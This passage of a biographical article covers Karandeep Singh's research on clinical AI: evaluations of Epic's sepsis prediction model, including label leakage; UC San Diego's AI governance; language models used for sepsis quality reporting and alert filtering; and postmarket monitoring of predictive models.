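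This pattern is unfortunate because hospitals with many such patients have the most to gain from a good warning system. One plausible explanation is that cancer and other chronic illnesses cause some of the same abnormal results as sepsis, making them harder for the model to tell apart. But nine hospitals is a small sample for comparing hospital characteristics, especially ones that tend to occur together. A large cancer center, for example, is likely to have more sepsis as well, and the number of encounters does little to separate the two.

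### Predictions made before treatment

The retest at Michigan had raised the question of whether the model identified sepsis before clinicians suspected it. Doctors who suspect sepsis often order a blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood, or give antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria. If the model uses those orders as predictors, its score rises because a doctor already suspects sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage.

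Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for it in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The computer scientist Jenna Wiens was the corresponding author, and Singh was one of the eight authors. The team took each patient's highest score within a given period, measured how well it separated patients with sepsis from the rest, and then repeated this with shorter periods. In the strictest version, they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which is also common when doctors suspect sepsis.

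| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row is close to the 2021 result of 0.63. In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave staff almost no information. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers applied the cutoff to one type of order at a time, blood cultures made the most difference (an AUC of 0.53) and fluids the least (0.61). In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Wiens said the team suspected that some of the model's data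 "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion."

Label leakage is probably not the whole explanation. Patients have fewer test results early in their stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To account for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on doctors' orders. When they excluded scores from after treatment was ordered, the comparison model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger drop is what one would expect if Epic's model relied on doctors' orders, but the comparison model, which could not have relied on them, still fell by more than half as much.

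Using each patient's highest score may also have made the model look worse. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, so the model had little time to give them a high score. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days, so they had many more chances to get an unusually high score. This could help explain an AUC slightly below 0.5. Even so, the results are strong evidence that, at Michigan, the model was not finding sepsis before doctors suspected it.

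### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of the model in November 2022. *A crash course in AI* mentions the overhaul right after the 2021 study, but that order does not show that the study caused it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), version 2 replaces the fixed weights with gradient-boosted decision trees, the method Singh's lab used for its kidney-injury model. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients, and the model now predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. These changes address two of the disputes over the first version, how to define sepsis and whether a model from three health systems would work elsewhere.

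The new version seems to be considerably more accurate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems. Independent tests of the first version had found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

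But version 2's results still varied a good deal between health systems, its positive predictive value was low, and it generated many alerts. The researchers in the four-system study advised hospitals to test it locally and find ways to silence some alerts. Version 2 also still uses data on procedures and medications given, so a high AUC could again partly reflect what clinicians have already noticed. Hospitals can check this by repeating the analysis by Kamran and Tjandra's group, using only scores from before treatment.

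### Citations in policy documents

The White House drew on the 2021 sepsis study in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding set of principles published in October 2022. The section on safe and effective systems uses the sepsis model as an example of a product that hundreds of hospitals had adopted but that did worse in an independent study than its designer had claimed. It also mentions the model's false alerts and the resulting alert fatigue, in which staff who get too many warnings stop paying attention to them.

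UC San Diego Health lists other bodies that have cited Singh's research: the US Department of Health and Human Services, the US Government Accountability Office, the US National Academy of Medicine, New York City (in its AI strategy), the UK's Regulatory Horizons Council and New Zealand's Ministry of Health. It does not specify which papers they cited.

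## Chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, since December 2023

Singh was interviewing with UC San Diego Health to help lead its innovation unit, the Joan and Irwin Jacobs Center for Health Innovation. He told Siwicki that if the health system had an arm for innovation, he wanted it also to have a role for AI governance and responsible use. Those conversations led to the post of chief health AI officer, which he took up on December 29, 2023. The University of California health systems in San Francisco and Davis had created similar posts earlier that year.

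The Jacobs Center was founded in September 2021. In early 2023 it received $22 million from Joan and Irwin Jacobs, which helped it set up "mission control," a hub that uses AI to manage patient flow, according to UC San Diego Health. Christopher Longhurst, a pediatrician who was also the health system's chief medical officer and chief digital officer, was the center's founder and executive director. He became one of Singh's main collaborators.

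In a January 2024 interview with the *San Diego Union-Tribune*, republished as the Jacobs Center for Health Innovation's *Healthcare AI at UCSD Health*, Singh gave two reasons for having a chief health AI officer: someone has to be accountable for how a health system uses AI, and someone who knows the available tools should take part when leaders plan how to organize care. He told Siwicki that different people in a health system often understand different parts of an AI-driven process, but no one is clearly accountable for it. He also kept an academic lab at the university.

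When Singh arrived, UC San Diego Health's emergency departments were already using a sepsis prediction tool developed in-house, and the health system was running about 15 pilots of generative AI. In one pilot, software from Epic and Microsoft drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors to edit. He told Health Data Management that he wanted to find what these projects had in common and build it into the hospital's procedures, so that the next ten pilots would take much less work than the first ten.

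### Forecasting and the review of new tools

One of the in-house tools forecasts how many patients will be "boarding" on each of the next ten days. A doctor has admitted these patients, but they are still in the emergency department. They take up space and staff time, so their number affects how long everyone else waits. The health system decided to build the tool before Singh arrived. He read its source code, worked with the data scientists on problems in the data, and had them compare the method with newer ones. The mission control staff use the forecasts to try to shorten waits.

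Singh did not tell Siwicki how accurate the forecasts were or whether waits had shortened. Accuracy should be fairly easy to check, since the hospital knows the true count within ten days. The effect on waiting times is harder to measure, because emergency departments also get busier and quieter for other reasons.

By September 2025, Singh was sorting proposed tools by risk. A tool went to the full governance committee if it affected many services or roles, acted without a human in the loop, drove decisions about care, or changed people's jobs. Other tools got a quicker review. Under these criteria, a sepsis alert would need full review because it drives decisions about care, but a program that sorts one office's paperwork for a clerk to check probably would not.

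This saves the committee's time for the tools most likely to cause harm, which matters when a hospital has dozens of proposals. The weak point is the first sorting, because the way doctors use a tool can change. Doctors who edit every drafted reply at first may later approve most of them unread, leaving the tool without much of the human review the committee counted on when classifying it.

### Views on generative AI

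In January 2024 Singh expected the earliest changes to come from large language models, like the one behind ChatGPT. He mentioned drafting replies to patients, summarizing long hospital stays and writing visit notes from recorded conversations. He thought automated decision-making was "very far away," because much of a clinician's work is finding out what a particular patient values. His 2025 review criteria nonetheless covered tools that act without a human in the loop.

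He also said the same tool can help or hinder depending on how staff use it. A program that interrupts radiologists whenever it finds a possible abnormality on a scan may only add to their work. If it instead moves the most suspicious scans to the front of the queue, radiologists read the same images in a more useful order.

In spring 2024 he told Health Data Management that many more people were now measuring whether models predict what they should, but that there was still too little evidence on whether the predictions improved anything. A model can identify patients who are likely to return to the hospital without helping anyone fix the reasons they return. He also thought that expanding access should be an early priority for AI that delivers care, because the realistic alternative for some Americans is no care at all.

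Singh does not think language models should be used as risk calculators. A conventional predictive model is built to output a probability, and researchers can check its calibration. A language model will also produce a number when asked for a patient's risk, but nothing in how it generates text ensures that the number matches the actual rate of events.

For tools that write, he favors scoring the output against a rubric of explicit criteria and having people try the tool. Sensitivity and positive predictive value don't work well for a discharge summary, since many summaries of the same stay could be good. A rubric makes reviewers' judgments comparable but covers only the faults its writers thought of. Hands-on use can reveal others, though a few enthusiastic testers may not represent the staff who will have to use the tool.

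### Language models for quality reporting

Two of his studies at UC San Diego used language models for a narrower task, finding facts in patients' charts. Shamim Nemati, a biomedical informatics researcher at the university, was the senior author of both, and Singh was a middle author. Gabriel Wardi, an emergency and critical care physician who directs the hospital's sepsis program, also worked on both.

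US hospitals must report to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services how well they follow SEP-1, a set of required steps for treating severe sepsis. A patient's care passes only if it meets every applicable requirement, and checking this takes a 63-step chart review. At UC San Diego, an outside company's analysts reviewed charts first, followed by nurses and then a physician. In *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could do the review.

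The group turned the 63 steps into an ordinary computer program. The program applied fixed rules to steps that needed only structured data, such as a laboratory result. If a step needed information from the notes, the program retrieved the six most relevant passages and gave them to a language model with the question. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics card, so patient data stayed within the hospital's secure system.

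The test set was all 100 cases the hospital had reported from January to May 2022. In 90 cases, the software and the human reviewers agreed on whether the care passed, failed or fell outside the measure (kappa 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.92). A physician reviewed the ten disagreements and sided with the software in four. In one of the software's errors, the language model classified a patient as receiving comfort care only because of palliative radiation.

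The 90% figure is less informative than it looks, because the software placed 61 of the 100 cases outside the measure and had to judge the care itself in only 39. The physician also rechecked only a tenth of the cases on which software and humans agreed, so errors they shared could have gone unnoticed. But human review is not a very high standard. Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three reviewers judging whether care had passed agreed with a kappa of only 0.39.

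The same 39 cases show why a hospital might want to automate the work. The software judged 19 of them compliant, or 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 65%. After five months of reporting, the hospital could not tell whether it was meeting the standard for a third of its patients or for two-thirds. Software could review every patient soon after discharge.

The group then tested whether faster feedback changes what doctors do. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) describes how they randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians to two groups between December 2024 and July 2025. Physicians in one group got an email about each of their sepsis cases after the software had reviewed it at discharge, and occasionally a call from Wardi. The others heard about a case only if it was in the hospital's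 monthly sample of 20, usually three or four months later.

| | Prompt feedback | Usual feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 180 | 121 |
| Care met the SEP-1 standard | 82.9% | 70.1% |
| Failed the fluid requirement | 1.7% | 13.2% |

The estimated improvement was 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). Most of it seems to have come from the requirement to give a large volume of intravenous fluid, which a doctor can also satisfy by documenting why a patient should get less. More patients in the prompt-feedback group received the full volume, but that difference was not statistically significant. Better record-keeping may therefore explain much of the improvement.

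Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly, though the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths. Three experts also checked the software's output for every case that was counted, so the trial tested the software combined with expert review. It was still a randomized test of whether an AI tool changes care, and Singh had said in 2024 that such tests were in short supply. The hospital has since replaced the outside company's chart reviews with an AI-based process that still involves a person.

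### Language models and sepsis alerts

The second study was about COMPOSER, the in-house sepsis tool already running when Singh arrived. It is a neural network that uses vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data to predict sepsis up to four hours ahead. An earlier study found that in-hospital sepsis deaths were 17% lower, in relative terms, after two emergency departments began using it. That study was a quality improvement project without random assignment, so other changes in care could have contributed.

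COMPOSER gave many false alarms, especially when its score was near the alert threshold. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues added a language model for those cases. If the score was above 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 1, the system sent an alert as before. If it was between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searched the patient's notes for about 50 signs and symptoms, such as fever or a positive blood culture. A separate formula then used those findings to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and pancreatitis. The system sent an alert only if severe sepsis was among the top five and the language model had found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

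The group also tried simply asking the language model whether patients in the uncertain range had sepsis. The results for emergency visits from October to December 2023 were as follows:

| System | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| With the language model asked directly about sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| With the language model finding signs and a formula ranking conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% |

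The middle row fits Singh's view that language models should not estimate risk. The combined system did about as well when the group ran it on 754 visits in May and June 2024, with a sensitivity of 70.8% and a positive predictive value of 58.2%. Staff did not see the alerts, so the study could not show whether patients would benefit.

The group's methods probably made these figures too favorable. The study included only patients whose COMPOSER score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, so patients with sepsis whose scores never rose that high did not count as misses. The group also scored alerts unevenly. An alert was correct for a patient with sepsis if severe sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but it was a false alarm for a patient without sepsis only if severe sepsis ranked first. As described, an alert for a patient without sepsis would not count against the system if severe sepsis ranked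 third, although a nurse would still have to answer it. Shashikumar and colleagues compared their results with those of the 2021 Michigan test of Epic's model, but these differences in method make the comparison unfair to Epic.

Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The group took this as a sign that the alerts could be useful even without sepsis. But in the uncertain range the system sends an alert only if it finds such a suspicion in the notes, so the alert may often repeat what a doctor has already written. Singh and his Michigan colleagues had found a similar problem in Epic's model. The San Diego group did exclude patients who had already received antibiotics, which removes the most obvious cases.

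### Who should monitor the models

When Singh started in San Diego, he wanted the health system to verify companies' claims through its own research. He told Siwicki that it should ask vendors for help but independently check at least the tools likely to have a large effect. Otherwise, a hospital keeps adding tools with no good basis for deciding which to turn off. He has since concluded that a health system cannot monitor every model itself.

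Part of the reason is the number of models, but monitoring is also difficult. In a 2025 paper on postmarket surveillance (checking a product after it is in use), Singh and three Michigan researchers, Sardar Ansari, Brittany Baur and Andrew Admon, described how a model that works can appear to be failing. If the model warns of an event and staff prevent it, the records show a warning but no event, which looks like a false alarm.

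Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. If staff didn't respond, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would have the event. Now suppose staff treat every flagged patient. Only the effectiveness of the treatment differs between the rows below. The AUC is based on only two scores, "flagged" and "not flagged".

| Treatment of flagged patients | Events, flagged | Events, not flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
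|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (silent running) | 60 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 0.80 |
| Prevents half of events | 30 | 20 | 60% | 15% | 0.71 |
| Prevents 90% of events | 6 | 20 | 23% | 3% | 0.52 |

In the last row the hospital has prevented 54 of 80 events, and the model looks barely better than guessing. A hospital that judged it by these figures might retrain it or switch it off. Ansari, Baur, Singh and Admon showed the same effect with a published model. They changed the records to simulate staff treating more of the flagged patients and preventing some of the events, and the measured AUC fell although the model had not changed.

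Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, went through possible remedies, this time without Singh. A hospital could hide the scores for a random group of patients, but that is hard to justify once clinicians rely on them. It could track patients' outcomes instead, but those also depend on whether staff trust the model and whether a good treatment exists. The three propose estimating how much the model has changed the event rate and correcting for it:

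$$\text{true PPV} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)}$$

Here PPV is positive predictive value, $P(D \mid A)$ is the share of flagged patients who have the event, $P(A)$ is the share of all patients who are flagged, and $CE$ is the change in the overall event rate caused by the model. In the second row of the example, the event rate falls from 8% to 5%, so $CE$ is −0.03. The formula gives 0.15 + 0.03/0.2, or 0.30, which is the PPV from silent running.

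The hospital cannot observe $CE$ directly, so it has to estimate how well the treatment works from its own records. Sicker patients are more likely to get the treatment, and the hospital cannot be sure it has adjusted for every such difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not yet work for a sepsis model that updates its score throughout a stay.

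These difficulties are relevant to whether hospitals should leave monitoring to vendors. A vendor can compare the same model across many hospitals and has engineers who can fix it, while a small hospital may have no one to do either. Hospital and surgeons' groups have argued this to the Food and Drug Administration, according to MedTech Dive. The hospital group said that rural hospitals especially may lack the staff for monitoring, and that users have difficulty finding flaws in a "black box" model.

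But a vendor has a commercial interest in good results, and it may define success differently from the hospital, as Epic had with the onset of sepsis. It may also not know what staff did after an alert, so it could mistake a successful program for a failing model, or attribute a real decline in the model's performance to successful treatment. It would be sensible for vendors to watch for technical faults and changes in accuracy at all their customers, while hospitals supply data on treatment and test the few tools that could do the most harm. Hospitals would still need some local expertise to do this. In October 2025 Singh and Longhurst, with many coauthors, published a paper on building such capacity at hospitals that lack it.

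### New roles and recognition in 2025 and 2026

Longhurst left to become chief executive of Seattle Children's, a pediatric health system, on January 5, 2026. He was still executive director of the Jacobs Center when Seattle Children's (2025) announced his appointment in October 2025. Singh had succeeded him as executive director by July 2026 and remains chief health AI officer, according to Singh's biography at AcademyHealth, a health research organization. Aquinde reported in *Shaping the Future of Health Innovation and AI* that Alexander Khalessi was UC San Diego Health's chief innovation officer by August 2026.

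The American College of Medical Informatics elected Singh a fellow in 2025. The citation, in AMIA's *Historic ACMI Biography*, mentions his work on the Epic sepsis model, AI governance and policy. The health news outlet STAT put him on its 2025 STATUS List, according to a university newsletter, *Defining the Future of Academic Biomedical Informatics in Digital Transformation*.

He has continued his policy work alongside the hospital job. In November 2025 he was one of eight named authors on an American Society of Nephrology statement about the responsible use of AI in kidney care. The Jacobs Center for Health Innovation also lists a response to the White House's AI Action Plan among his recent articles. He was the last-listed author, and Longhurst a co-author, on a November 2025 paper in *JAMA Surgery* about using data to maintain surgical preference cards, which list the instruments and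 supplies each surgeon wants for an operation.
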